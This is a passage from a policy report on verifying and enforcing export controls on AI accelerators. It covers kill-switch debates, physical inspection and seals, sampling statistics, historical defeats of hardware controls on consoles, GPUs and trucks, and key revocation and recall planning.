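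NVIDIA replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The company argued that any such feature would also give hackers a way in. NVIDIA repeated the denial when it announced Fleet Intelligence that December.

NVIDIA has a good argument against a secret command that turns chips off, since anyone who discovered the command could use it. The argument doesn't apply to a delay check, because the chip only signs a random number with a key it already has, which doesn't let the landmark stop the chip or read its data. NVIDIA's denial is also consistent with Fleet Intelligence, which runs as software on the server.

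China's concern still has some basis. Because NVIDIA's firmware is closed, foreign owners can't reliably confirm that a future update won't add a control, and a company that had installed a backdoor would also deny it. If outsiders can't examine the design, some governments may come to prefer Huawei's chips, although Transformer judged in September 2025 that these were far behind American chips in quality and quantity.

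*The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety page that argues for the bill of that name, claims that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. The clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop the chip outside a permitted area. A maker could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one in another law.

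According to Infobae, Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors, with each chip verifying its licence before it connects. This would address the main weakness of location checks, because a chip that didn't respond would eventually stop working, giving its owner a reason to make contact. Although a published licensing rule isn't a secret backdoor, the bill would confirm much of what China says it fears, because a foreign company would lose the use of its chips if the United States refused to renew its licence.

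The proposal also needs better protection than location checks do, because the owner of a licensed chip can gain by breaking the licence check itself, whereas the owner of a tracked chip can gain only by hiding where it is. Ansari rates hardware-enforced licensing as still needing research. If the proposal required a chip to verify its licence only before it went online, a smuggler could avoid the check by never connecting it.

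## Inspecting devices in person

A remote check can't show where a device has gone if it stops responding, or whether somebody has soldered a wire to the board of one that still responds. An inspector in the data centre can look for missing devices and added wires, but needs a record of what should be there.

### The steps of an inspection

That record has to start at the factory, before the owner receives the device. The maker notes each unit's serial number, public key and seal number, and takes photographs, X-ray images and electrical measurements. Without this baseline, an inspector who finds an unfamiliar component can't tell whether the owner added it or the factory changed suppliers. The owner must not be able to edit the record. Two governments that distrust each other would each want a copy.

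| Step | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline record at manufacture | Nothing alone, but later steps depend on it | Alterations made before the record |
| Count and serial numbers | Missing or extra devices | A label moved to another device |
| Seals | An opening that damaged or replaced the seal | A seal that somebody restored or copied well |
| Visual check | Added wires, missing parts, tool marks | Anything under a cover or inside a chip's package |
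| X-ray or other imaging | Hidden parts that somebody added or removed | Changed firmware, and most changes to single transistors |
| Electrical fingerprint | Altered connections or a substituted chip | Changes as small as those from heat and ageing |
| Destructive examination | Changes to the chip's own circuits | Alterations on every device left intact |

An inspector can count every device in a building but can X-ray only some and destroy only a few. An owner can print a new label, so when counting, the inspector should also send each chip a challenge and check that the key in its reply belongs with the serial number on the label.

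In a destructive examination, specialists strip a chip layer by layer and compare its circuits with the approved design. This is the step most likely to find a wire cut with a focused ion beam, but it destroys a working accelerator each time. Looking for a backdoor planted at the factory requires destroying fewer chips, because any chip from the production run would contain it. The specialists would still have to recognise the backdoor among billions of transistors, and they would miss it if the approved design already included it.

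None of these steps reveals a copied key. After an attack like TEE.fail, which records a server's memory traffic, the owner can remove the recording equipment and leave a server that looks normal. An inspector could disconnect the server and check whether any other device still responds using its key, but an owner who expected this test would first switch off any device using the copy.

### How seals fail

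A seal should be hard to reattach, or to replace with a copy, without leaving signs an inspector would notice. Seals normally carry serial numbers so that a new one won't match the records.

Roger Johnston led the Vulnerability Assessment Team, which tested seals at Los Alamos and later at Argonne, two US national laboratories. The team studied 244 designs in detail, from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones. It counted a seal as defeated only if someone opened and resealed it without the normal inspection detecting this. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, reports that one practised person with low-tech tools could defeat every design. These are the figures for the fastest attack on each:

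| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking one more seal | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

At the median speed, one person could defeat the seals on 10,000 devices in about 120 hours, or three working weeks, with $900 in supplies. An ordinary seal therefore adds almost nothing to *c*, the cost per device in the earlier cost model. The attacker still has to alter the device under the seal, and the team often took much longer to learn to do an attack well than to devise it.

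Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones. Prices varied by a factor of 10,000, but each extra dollar added only about 0.3 seconds to the average time needed to defeat a seal.

The evidence that inspectors would have missed these attacks is weaker than it appears from the table. The team developed 393 attacks but proved only 7% of them in rigorous blind tests with the seals' actual users or inspectors. For 30%, a briefing was enough to convince the users, and for 34% the team relied on its own experience because it had no users to test against.

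A separate blind test supports the team's pessimism. At a seals conference in 2006, 71 tamper-detection experts examined packaging that a college student on the team had tampered with by simple methods. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) reports that the experts did statistically no better than random guessing. The test used packaging rather than servers, but data-centre staff with no training in seals are unlikely to do better than these specialists.

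Johnston thought 60% of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures, most of them changes to how people install and inspect seals. Inspectors need to know the likely attacks on each seal they check, handle samples of attacked seals, and practise. Johnston and Warner argue that a seal is no better than its "use protocol", the rules for everything from buying and storing seals to training inspectors and disposing of used seals. Storage matters, for example, because an attacker who can take blank seals from a storeroom may not need to defeat the one on the device.

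The team also built more than 20 prototypes of what it called "anti-evidence" seals. An ordinary seal has to preserve signs of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to hide them. An anti-evidence seal stores a secret and erases it when opened, so the attacker would have to restore information they don't have. A tamper-responsive enclosure that erases its keys works the same way and has the same problems with battery life and false alarms that Johnston and Warner acknowledge in their seals.

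### New Jersey's voting machines

In 2008 New Jersey relied on seals to stop anyone from replacing the vote-counting firmware in its voting machines. Andrew Appel, a Princeton computer scientist, examined the seals as an expert witness in a lawsuit over the machines. *Security Seals on Voting Machines* (Appel, 2011) lists eight conditions that must all hold for a seal to work. The seal must be in place whenever an attacker has access, and there must be no way around it. It must be hard to remove and put back, or to replace with another. Officials must keep protected records of the serial numbers, inspect the seals against those records, train the inspectors, and act on anything suspicious.

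New Jersey's original arrangement failed almost all of them. Poll workers were supposed to write down a seal's number when they removed it, but in a sample of 50 forms from the February 2008 primary, only half contained a number. That November, Appel and other observers watched workers close the polls in five precincts. In about half of the precincts, the workers didn't know what to do with the seals, and in two they left the seals on the floor. The workers' two hours of training on running a polling place had included nothing specific to seals.

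The state responded by adding more seals. In court, Appel removed and replaced every seal in the state's third arrangement in less than 45 minutes, including the seven minutes it would take to open an unsealed machine and swap its memory chips. The judge wrote that most of the seals looked unaltered to her untrained eye. Avi Rubin, a computer security expert quoted in Princeton CITP's *Unpeeling the mystique of tamper-indicating seals*, learned to recognise tape that somebody had peeled off, but only "with great effort and concentration". He didn't see election judges taking that much care.

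The state's next plan used six kinds of seal in nine places on each machine. Johnston testified that he had never seen more than three on one system, even in nuclear safeguards, and that so many would reduce security because inspectors couldn't concentrate on any of them. One adhesive seal was so delicate that the state's elections director ruined nine before he managed to apply one, and even that one had gaps. An inspector might mistake such gaps for tampering, and if intact seals often look damaged, inspectors learn to ignore damage.

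Other researchers found ways to rig the machines without touching any of the seals. In February 2010 the judge ordered the state to write a protocol for using seals. The state missed the July deadline, and by late September it still hadn't chosen which seals to use.

Appel thinks seals can work for a limited time on a container designed for them, if attackers have limited access and the people in charge have good reason to report problems. An accelerator's owner has the device for years, controls access to it and has no reason to report a broken seal. A seal is therefore weak protection unless independent guards or cameras also limit what the owner can do unseen.

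Appel points out that election officials may have a stake in the result they are supposed to protect, so candidates and parties need their own trained witnesses, though he doubts that this is practical. Rival governments inspecting accelerators would have the same problem, so each would need its own inspectors who had practised on the exact seals in use. They would also need a rule for how to respond to broken seals, because anyone with scissors could cut one and cast suspicion on an honest company.

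### Seals and cameras in nuclear safeguards

The IAEA's nuclear inspectors supplement visual checks with seals that are examined later at headquarters. The agency's traditional metal seal is a small two-part cap that closes over the ends of a wire. Staff record the unique marks inside each cap before issuing it. An inspector later cuts the seal off, fits a new one and sends the old one to headquarters, where staff compare its marks with the record. An attacker therefore has to reproduce hidden details as well as the seal's appearance, but the agency learns whether the marks match only after the inspector has left.

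The IAEA also uses seals that inspectors can check on site. One kind contains a bundle of optical fibres, and closing the seal cuts some of them at random. The remaining fibres produce a pattern of light that the inspector photographs and compares with an earlier picture. Electronic seals record when somebody opened them, which helps the agency match an opening to a reported repair.

A camera may show who opened a container and what they took out, while a broken seal shows only that somebody opened it. The agency puts its cameras in tamper-indicating housings and authenticates their images so that an operator can't substitute old ones. Where material would be hard to measure again, it can use both a seal and a camera, since the two are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

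Johnston's results are a reason for caution about the seals. About 46 of the 244 designs played a role in nuclear safeguards, and in 2006 he wrote that none of the seals his team had seen, including those for nuclear use, required a high-tech attack to defeat. Those tests are 20 years old, so they don't show how well the agency's current seals would perform. But they suggest that an AI inspectorate should pay outsiders to attack its seals before relying on them.

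A camera also works only while the host country allows it. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras, and the agency could not later reconstruct everything that had happened while they were gone. The removal was a warning, but the agency could not tell from it how much equipment Iran had made since.

Cameras in a data centre could cover the doors, loading bays and sealed racks. They could record somebody carrying an accelerator out, but they would not show what the accelerators were computing. Companies would probably object less to cameras at the exits than to cameras pointed at their engineers' screens.

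Seals and cameras are no help at a site inspectors don't know about. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. The image wouldn't show that the building contained AI chips, so someone would still need to go inside.

### How Apple checks its AI servers

Apple already inspects AI hardware in this way for Private Cloud Compute, its service for requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's 2024 description of the system, *Private Cloud Compute*, lists attackers with physical access to a server or its supply chain as a threat.

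During manufacture, Apple inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them. It then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again by comparing data from independent sources, and an outside observer monitors the process. Apple issues a certificate for the server's keys only after these checks. Customers' phones don't send data to a server without a valid certificate, so a server that fails the inspection receives no customer data.

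In case an altered server escapes detection, Apple also prevents its network from steering a particular person's requests to a particular machine, so an attacker who compromised one server would see only a small, unpredictable share of the traffic. A compliance scheme can't limit the damage this way, because the owner of an altered accelerator decides what to run on it.

In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, so nobody can quietly delete or rewrite an old entry. For any component that could leak customer data if compromised, the software's attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent suppliers. InfoQ (2026) describes the ledger as a way to track every component without relying on Google's attestation.

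A regulator could copy much of this, especially the images taken before shipping, the outside observer and the rule that a device gets no certificate until it passes. The servers in Apple's own data centres are a better precedent than the Google version, which Apple announced as a preview whose full protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

Apple's incentives differ from those of a compliance device's owner, though. Apple wants to find altered servers because they would damage its reputation, and its staff can open any machine they suspect. An owner who had altered accelerators would try to keep inspectors away from them. Apple also checks each server before it enters service, whereas a regulator would have to keep inspecting devices for years afterwards.

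### Recognising an individual GPU

An inspector who returns after a year needs to confirm that the accelerator in the rack is the one listed in the factory record. The serial number is easy to copy, and a laboratory may have copied the chip's private key too.

A physical fingerprint could provide a second check. Like a PUF, it would rely on random manufacturing differences, which can affect how fast each part of a chip works. In *DrawnApart* (2022), Laor, Mehanna and colleagues told apart GPUs of the same model by timing small graphics tasks in a web browser. Adding this fingerprint to an existing browser-tracking method extended the median tracking time by up to 67%.

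The researchers wanted to show a threat to privacy, but an inspector would need a more reliable fingerprint than an advertiser does. If a fingerprint wrongly rejected 1% of genuine chips, an inspector who tested 300 would have to investigate about three false alarms. The measurements would also have to stay recognisable through changes in temperature, new drivers and years of heavy use.

A dishonest owner could also choose which chip to substitute. Suppose two different chips have a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching. A substitute picked at random would almost certainly fail, but an owner with 100,000 chips could measure them all and expect to find about ten that matched a given record. The owner also controls the server that runs the test and might return timings recorded from the original chip. The inspector should therefore use separate measuring equipment or a test that changes each time.

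Even a perfect fingerprint identifies only the chip. The owner could leave the genuine chip in place and change the wiring around it, and the fingerprint might still match.

### How many devices to examine

A thorough examination takes too long to repeat on 100,000 accelerators, so the inspector has to choose a sample. If a share *p* of the devices has been altered and the inspector examines *n* at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is

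1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a fraction *p* of the fleet has been altered, each sampled device has a chance of 1 − *p* of being unaltered, and the chance that all *n* sampled devices are unaltered is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If 1% of the fleet has been altered, a sample of 299 devices has a 95% chance of including at least one altered device.

An examination may also miss an alteration. If it detects one with probability *s*, *p* in the formula becomes *ps*. The table gives the approximate number of samples needed for a 95% chance of finding an altered device in a fleet of 100,000.

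| Altered devices | Samples if the examination always spots an alteration | Samples if it does so half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | 29 | 59 |
| 1,000 (1%) | 300 | 600 |
| 100 (0.1%) | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 10 (0.01%) | 30,000 | 60,000 |

The last row is somewhat too high because the formula assumes the sample is a small part of the fleet. When the examination always works, the true figure is about 26,000.

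Sampling is therefore a good way to find widespread tampering, which is all Petrie and Aarne require for verification, but it can easily miss a few altered devices.

Destroying 300 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $9 million. If 1% of the fleet had been altered, an inspector who destroyed only ten would have about a 10% chance of including an altered one. A more practical plan is to X-ray or measure 300 and destroy only those that look suspicious, plus a few chosen at random in case the first examination missed something.

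Inspecting more devices doesn't help if the examination can't detect the alteration. If the owner has edited circuits inside the chip, *s* is zero for a visual check, and an inspector could look at all 100,000 boards without finding anything. The halved detection rate in the table also assumes that the inspector has an independent 50% chance of spotting each altered device. If a skilled attacker has hidden every alteration equally well, the inspector may miss them all.

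The formula works only if inspectors choose devices individually and at random. Suppose an owner has put 1,000 altered accelerators together in 14 of the fleet's roughly 1,400 racks. If an inspector saves time by examining four complete racks of 72 devices, the chance of choosing one of those 14 racks is about 4%. Drawing the same number of devices, 288, individually from the whole fleet would raise the chance of including an altered one to about 94%. An owner who can predict the inspector's choice can lower the chance of detection further by keeping altered devices out of the aisle that inspectors usually visit.

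The inspector should draw the sample of devices on the day of the inspection, from a complete list that the owner has already confirmed. The owner may suspect the inspector of targeting a machine that holds trade secrets. To reassure both sides, each could commit to a secret random number before either reveals theirs, and the two numbers combined could determine which devices are chosen.

The owner must also be unable to swap devices between the announcement and the examination. An owner with 1,000 altered accelerators and a week's warning could replace them with clean ones from a warehouse. The sample would still be random, but *p* would be zero for the devices in the building. If the alteration were only an added circuit board, the owner might need just a few hours to remove it.

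To prevent this, the inspector can have every device answer a challenge at the start of the visit, then watch the exits and examine the chosen devices in place. If the owner has several sites, inspectors should take the inventory at all of them at once, because the owner could otherwise truck the same clean accelerators from one site to the next.

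## Estimating how long a control will last and planning for its failure

An inspection can show that owners have defeated a control, but whoever approves the control has to estimate beforehand how long it will last. No data-centre accelerator is known to have operated for years with a control that restricted its owner, so the closest evidence comes from consoles, graphics cards and trucks whose makers or regulators tried to limit what buyers could do with them.

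| Control | Released | First public defeat | Kind of weakness | Devices affected | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Xbox | November 2001 | 2002 | A secret that every console shared | All early consoles | Changed later consoles, which hackers also defeated |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | 2018 | Boot ROM flaw | All consoles with the first chip | Corrected the chip in later consoles |
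| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | Fault injection against the boot ROM | The 2013 model | No update can repair it, but a later model already had more protection |
| NVIDIA's mining limit on the RTX 3060 | February 2021 | March 2021 | An unrestricted driver from NVIDIA itself | Cards shipped before mid-May 2021, in some configurations | Withdrew the driver and changed new cards |
| Emission controls on diesel pickups | Model years from 2003 | By 2009 | Replaceable engine software and removable parts | About 15% of the trucks | Legal action, mainly against sellers |
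| Digital tachograph | Compulsory from May 2006 | By 2007 | False sensor signals, weak seals, misused cards | About 3% of vehicles checked | Stricter sensor rules, then a new model in 2019 |

For the consoles and the graphics card, the table shows which devices an owner could have unlocked, because nobody knows how many owners did. The truck and tachograph figures are estimates of actual tampering or misuse.

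### Two generations of Xbox

Console makers often sell the machine below cost and earn the money back on games, so copied games are a serious loss. Owners may want free games, an advantage in online play or the freedom to run their own software.

Every original Xbox relied on the same secret, which Andrew Huang, then a graduate student at MIT, had recovered by mid-2002. Over the next several years, hobbyists found many other cheap ways around the start-up checks, according to RET2 Systems' *JTAG Hacking the Original Xbox* (2023).

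Microsoft designed the Xbox One on the assumption that its owner would attack it. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) summarises a talk by Tony Chen, a Microsoft engineer. The designers trusted only the main processor and assumed that an attacker could reach all of its pins. They aimed to make a hack cost more than ten games, or about $600, rather than to make the console impossible to break. In the earlier cost model, that is a target for *c*, the cost per device.

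The console also had several layers of software, each with its own protection. According to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a conference talk summary, the keys changed between versions, so someone who broke one version couldn't decrypt or run later updates. In 2024 two researchers took control of the part of the system that runs apps. De Meo explains in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that this didn't allow piracy and gave owners roughly what Microsoft's official developer mode already offered. Microsoft fixed the flaw and blocked the app involved, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024).

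The boot ROM had no such fallback. In March 2026, more than 12 years after the console's release, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated an attack that broke it at the RE//verse conference. According to TechSpot (2026), this is the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences, and it gives control of every layer. The attack affects only the 2013 model, according to Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived* (2026). Microsoft had already added protection against physical disturbances to the later Xbox One X (Weston, *Hardening With Hardware*, 2018).

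The number of owners who could use the break is less clear. Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* (2026) repeats an estimate that as few as one attempt in a million succeeds. If each attempt took ten seconds, one success would take about 116 days on average. Few people would wait that long for an old console, but a company with 10,000 accelerators could attack all of them at once.

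The public date may also overstate how long the design lasted. According to 3mdeb's notes, Chen described a group that had bought several consoles, taken their chips apart and broken the protections with sophisticated tools. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) claimed only that nobody had cracked the console to enable piracy or cheating, so both accounts could be true. If the notes are right, specialists broke the protections at least six years before anyone did so publicly.

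Weak demand probably helped too. *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026), a blog post, argues that the console lasted partly because few people cared enough to break it. A blog post is weak evidence, but developer mode did give hobbyists a permitted way to run their own software. A compliance scheme could likewise reduce how many people look for flaws by licensing harmless uses quickly and cheaply.

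### NVIDIA's mining limit

In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying graphics cards faster than gamers could. NVIDIA designed the RTX 3060 to halve its own speed when mining, so a miner who removed the limit could earn about twice as much from each card. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* describes the limiter as a combination of hardware, start-up firmware and driver changes.

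NVIDIA's limit on cryptomining with the RTX 3060 lasted less than a month. Reports of outside workarounds were still in dispute when NVIDIA released a test driver that did not fully enforce the limit. Notebookcheck gives speeds of 45 to 50 million calculations a second with that driver, compared with 25 million under the limit. NVIDIA said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development", according to TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* The company withdrew the driver, but other websites already had copies.

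NVIDIA couldn't take the faulty driver back from people who had it, so it changed new cards, which left the loophole open on those already sold. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, cards shipped from mid-May 2021 needed newer drivers and wouldn't work with the faulty one.

Outsiders then recovered part of the speed on the newer cards, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that it said restored full speed on most of them. Four months later, Ethereum stopped using mining. The revised limit had therefore held, at least partly, for about 12 of the 16 months in which miners had a reason to remove it. The owner of an AI accelerator would have a reason to remove a limit for as long as the chip remained useful, probably several years.

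### Diesel pickups

Some truck owners remove emission controls to avoid the money and time needed to maintain them, and others do it for more power or better fuel economy. *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), a report from the US Environmental Protection Agency, estimates that owners removed the controls from more than 550,000 large diesel pickups between 2009 and 2019, or about 15% of the trucks of this type originally sold with them.

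The agency had sales data for about 352,000 of these trucks and extrapolated the rest. It counted one truck for each copy of the replacement engine software sold, because sellers usually lock each copy to a single vehicle. The true number could be higher, because the estimate covers only complete removals and leaves out 12 known products without sales data. In a podcast, EPA (2023) staff said that "no one really knows" the full extent, and that as many as 40% of all diesel trucks might be affected.

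About half of the tampering happened by the time a truck was three years old. Over their lifetimes, the tampered trucks will release as much extra nitrogen oxide as nine million additional compliant pickups would, more than twice the number of such trucks on the road. A control that still works on 85% of devices can therefore fail at its purpose if the other 15% do most of the harm.

Inspection has had limited success. The replacement software prevents the truck's warning system from triggering, so a test that relies on that system can miss the change. The Day's *550,000 pickups are cheating on diesel emissions* reports that many retailers sold the products openly online and often avoided penalties because the EPA had few enforcement staff. Komanoff's (2020) opinion column *Takeaways from America's Diesel Pickup Pollution Disaster* credits California with ending the practice, but the EPA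 did not test that claim in its report.

The agency concentrates on manufacturers and sellers, and has resolved more than 70 civil cases involving over a million products. This makes sense because, according to the estimate, only 28 manufacturers made the software for all those trucks. A regulator of AI chips might similarly achieve more by prosecuting the seller of an unlocking tool than by searching for each buyer.

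### Digital tachographs

A tachograph records how long a lorry or bus driver has been at the wheel. European law limits those hours, and a company that ignores the limits can undercut its competitors, since staff account for 30% to 40% of operating costs. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) called the digital tachograph a great improvement on the paper version, but still vulnerable. The Commission's researchers had reported on attacks against the digital version by 2007, a year after it became compulsory.

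The tachograph encrypts its records, so many cheats interfere with the signal from its motion sensor instead, which makes it record false information. Others use somebody else's driver card. Police organisations told the Commission informally that sensor manipulation made up about 30% of tachograph offences and that driver cards were involved in about 40% of tachograph fraud. The seals that should have exposed tampering varied in quality, and anyone could buy fakes online. Some of the workshops that fitted the seals were also dishonest or careless.

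In nine million roadside checks during 2007 and 2008, officers found about 300,000 offences involving the tachograph (roughly 3%). British authorities reported 10% to 20%. Officers tend to stop suspicious vehicles, which raises the rate, but manipulated sensors are hard to see at the roadside, which lowers it. The Commission assumed that 2% of the fleet broke the tachograph rules and put this at 45,000 vehicles, though 2% of the six million vehicles it counted would be 120,000.

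Nine million checks in two years is about one per vehicle every 16 months. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)405* (2024) gives only 3.56 million vehicles checked in a more recent two-year period, or about one check per vehicle every three years if the fleet was the same size. Regulators have meanwhile improved the tachograph. In 2009 they required a second source of motion data to compare with the sensor. Vehicles first registered from June 2019 have a tachograph that records satellite positions and can send data to inspectors over a short distance, according to the Council of the EU. Officers can use that data to choose which lorries to stop, which makes each check more useful.

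### What these records can predict

Five of the six controls have a clear release date, and four of those five were broken within two years of release. The six are not a random sample, so averaging them won't give a designer a reliable forecast. Journalists and researchers write about controls that fail spectacularly or last unusually long, and seldom about those that nobody attacked.

We can still calculate how reliable a control would need to be. If the chance of a public defeat is *h* each year, the chance of lasting *T* years is (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>. At 20% a year, a control has a 41% chance of lasting four years. For a 90% chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk has to be below 2.6%. None of these records is nearly enough to establish that a new design's risk is that low.

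Controls on data-centre accelerators may outlast those on these products or fail sooner. There are far fewer accelerators than consoles, so fewer hobbyists have one to experiment on, and attackers can spread the cost of developing a method across fewer devices. But a $30,000 chip justifies a much more expensive attack than a $500 console. Hobbyists usually publish a break to gain a reputation, whereas a company or state that had disabled the controls on its own accelerators would keep quiet, so the first publicly known defeat might come years after the first actual one.

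Accelerators are also easier to visit than the trucks, because 100,000 of them may fit on one site. The EPA found invoices for defeat products in all 50 states and about 83% of US counties. Drones and delivery robots are more like the trucks, because many small owners keep them in many places and an independent mechanic can work on them.

A regulator should plan for a new control to fail within its first two years. The Xbox One's careful design held for 12 years, but few people badly wanted to break it, which is unlikely to be true of an export control on AI chips.

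### Containing one broken device

If each accelerator in a fleet of 100,000 has its own key, a laboratory that breaks one and copies its key compromises only that device. But the maker has to create and record 100,000 identities, and an honest owner who replaces a faulty chip has to register the new one before using it. Separate keys help only if the devices share no deeper secret. According to 3mdeb, the Xbox One had a global key that was available only during the boot ROM stage, the stage Gaasedelen broke.

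Revoking a key means telling every verifier to reject it, but someone has to notice the theft first, and an attack like TEE.fail can leave the machine looking normal. A verifier can detect some copied keys by having each device number its reports. If the accelerator and an attacker with a copy of its key both send a report numbered 501, one of them is false. The attacker can avoid this check by stopping the accelerator from sending its own reports.

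Revocations also have to reach every verifier. Drivers could easily declare a tachograph card lost or stolen and obtain another, so European countries set up a network to exchange card statuses. In 2011 Portugal and Denmark still weren't connected, and Lithuania answered fewer than 70% of the requests it received. If a verifier accepts a key when it gets no answer, cheats can use revoked keys, but if it refuses the key, honest owners can be locked out by a fault in a server they don't control.

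Revoking one key does little harm to honest owners unless it is the wrong key, so they need a quick way to appeal. Revoking a whole production run does much more harm. If attackers have bypassed the controls on 50 accelerators from a run of 20,000 and nobody knows which 50, revoking the entire run also stops 19,950 legitimate devices worth about $600 million.

Credentials that expire limit the harm when a revocation doesn't reach everyone. If a device needs a new certificate every 30 days, a revoked device can keep using its old one for at most 30 days. Expiration doesn't stop a thief who has copied a device's key without being detected, because the thief can use the key to request each renewal. The authority could require an inspection before some renewals, but honest owners would then have to wait for an inspector.

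Expiry also makes honest owners depend on the service that issues the credentials. In July 2026, a licensing service failure disrupted Xbox gaming for 16 hours, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Vows To Fix Xbox Licensing Glitch After 16-Hour Gaming Outage* (2026). Digital Citizen's *Xbox Explains Major Service Outage and Plans Fixes for Licensing Failures* reports that the failure affected even some games on disc, and that Microsoft planned to fix both the service and how consoles respond when it is down.

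Early renewal would prevent most shutdowns caused by an outage of the renewal service. If every device renewed when half of its credential's life remained, a 16-hour outage would stop about a third of a fleet using one-day credentials, for up to four hours per device. With 30-day credentials, the same outage would stop no devices, and the service could be down for 15 days before the first one halted. The longer period also suits a drone that spends weeks out of contact, but a revoked device could keep working for up to 30 days instead of one.

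### Replacing what an update can't repair

A firmware update is the cheapest repair if the flaw is in code that the maker can change. It can protect the other 99,999 accelerators before the laboratory's method spreads. Since owners can refuse an update, the authority should renew credentials only for devices whose attestation reports show the new version. Honest owners have to test the update and restart their machines, perhaps during a long training run.

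International use adds a delay to updates. Petrie and Aarne propose that an update be accepted only when enough of the parties named in advance have approved it, with different approvals required for different kinds of change. This protects each country from an update that secretly favours another. But if three of five governments must approve an urgent repair, every accelerator stays vulnerable until the third government signs. The parties could agree in advance on a faster procedure for updates that only close a flaw, though they would still have to examine the code to confirm that it did nothing else.

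No update can repair a boot ROM. If the control is part of the accelerator, the only complete remedy is to replace the accelerator. Replacing 100,000 of them at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion. If the control is on a separate $500 module, replacing every module would cost $50 million, or 1.7% of the value of the fleet. At 15 minutes per module, 50 technicians would need about three months. Because an owner could also swap such a module for a fake, each replacement should be supervised, and the accelerator should not run with a module that the authority hasn't registered.

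A factory may need many months to produce a new chip, so the authority or the maker should keep replacement modules in reserve before a flaw appears. Modules identical to the installed ones would cover individual breakdowns and thefts but would have the same boot ROM flaw, so at least part of the reserve should use a different design. The reserve also needs protection, because a thief who took unregistered modules from the warehouse could study them without an owner reporting any missing.

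Spare accelerators are a worse investment. A 2% reserve for the fleet would cost $60 million, lose value every year and replace only 2,000 devices, while a full set of spare modules would cost less. Either reserve alone would use up most or all of the 1% to 2% extra cost that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would ordinarily accept. They think developers would tolerate about 20% if senior leaders strongly supported the scheme.

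Owners will object to paying for a recall when they have done nothing wrong, and the maker will be reluctant to admit that its chip needs one. Before the first sale, the regulator should therefore decide who can order a replacement, what evidence is enough, who pays, and whether accelerators may keep running while their owners wait for new modules. Honest owners would lose three months of work if every accelerator had to stop, but anyone who knew the flaw could exploit it during that time if they kept running.
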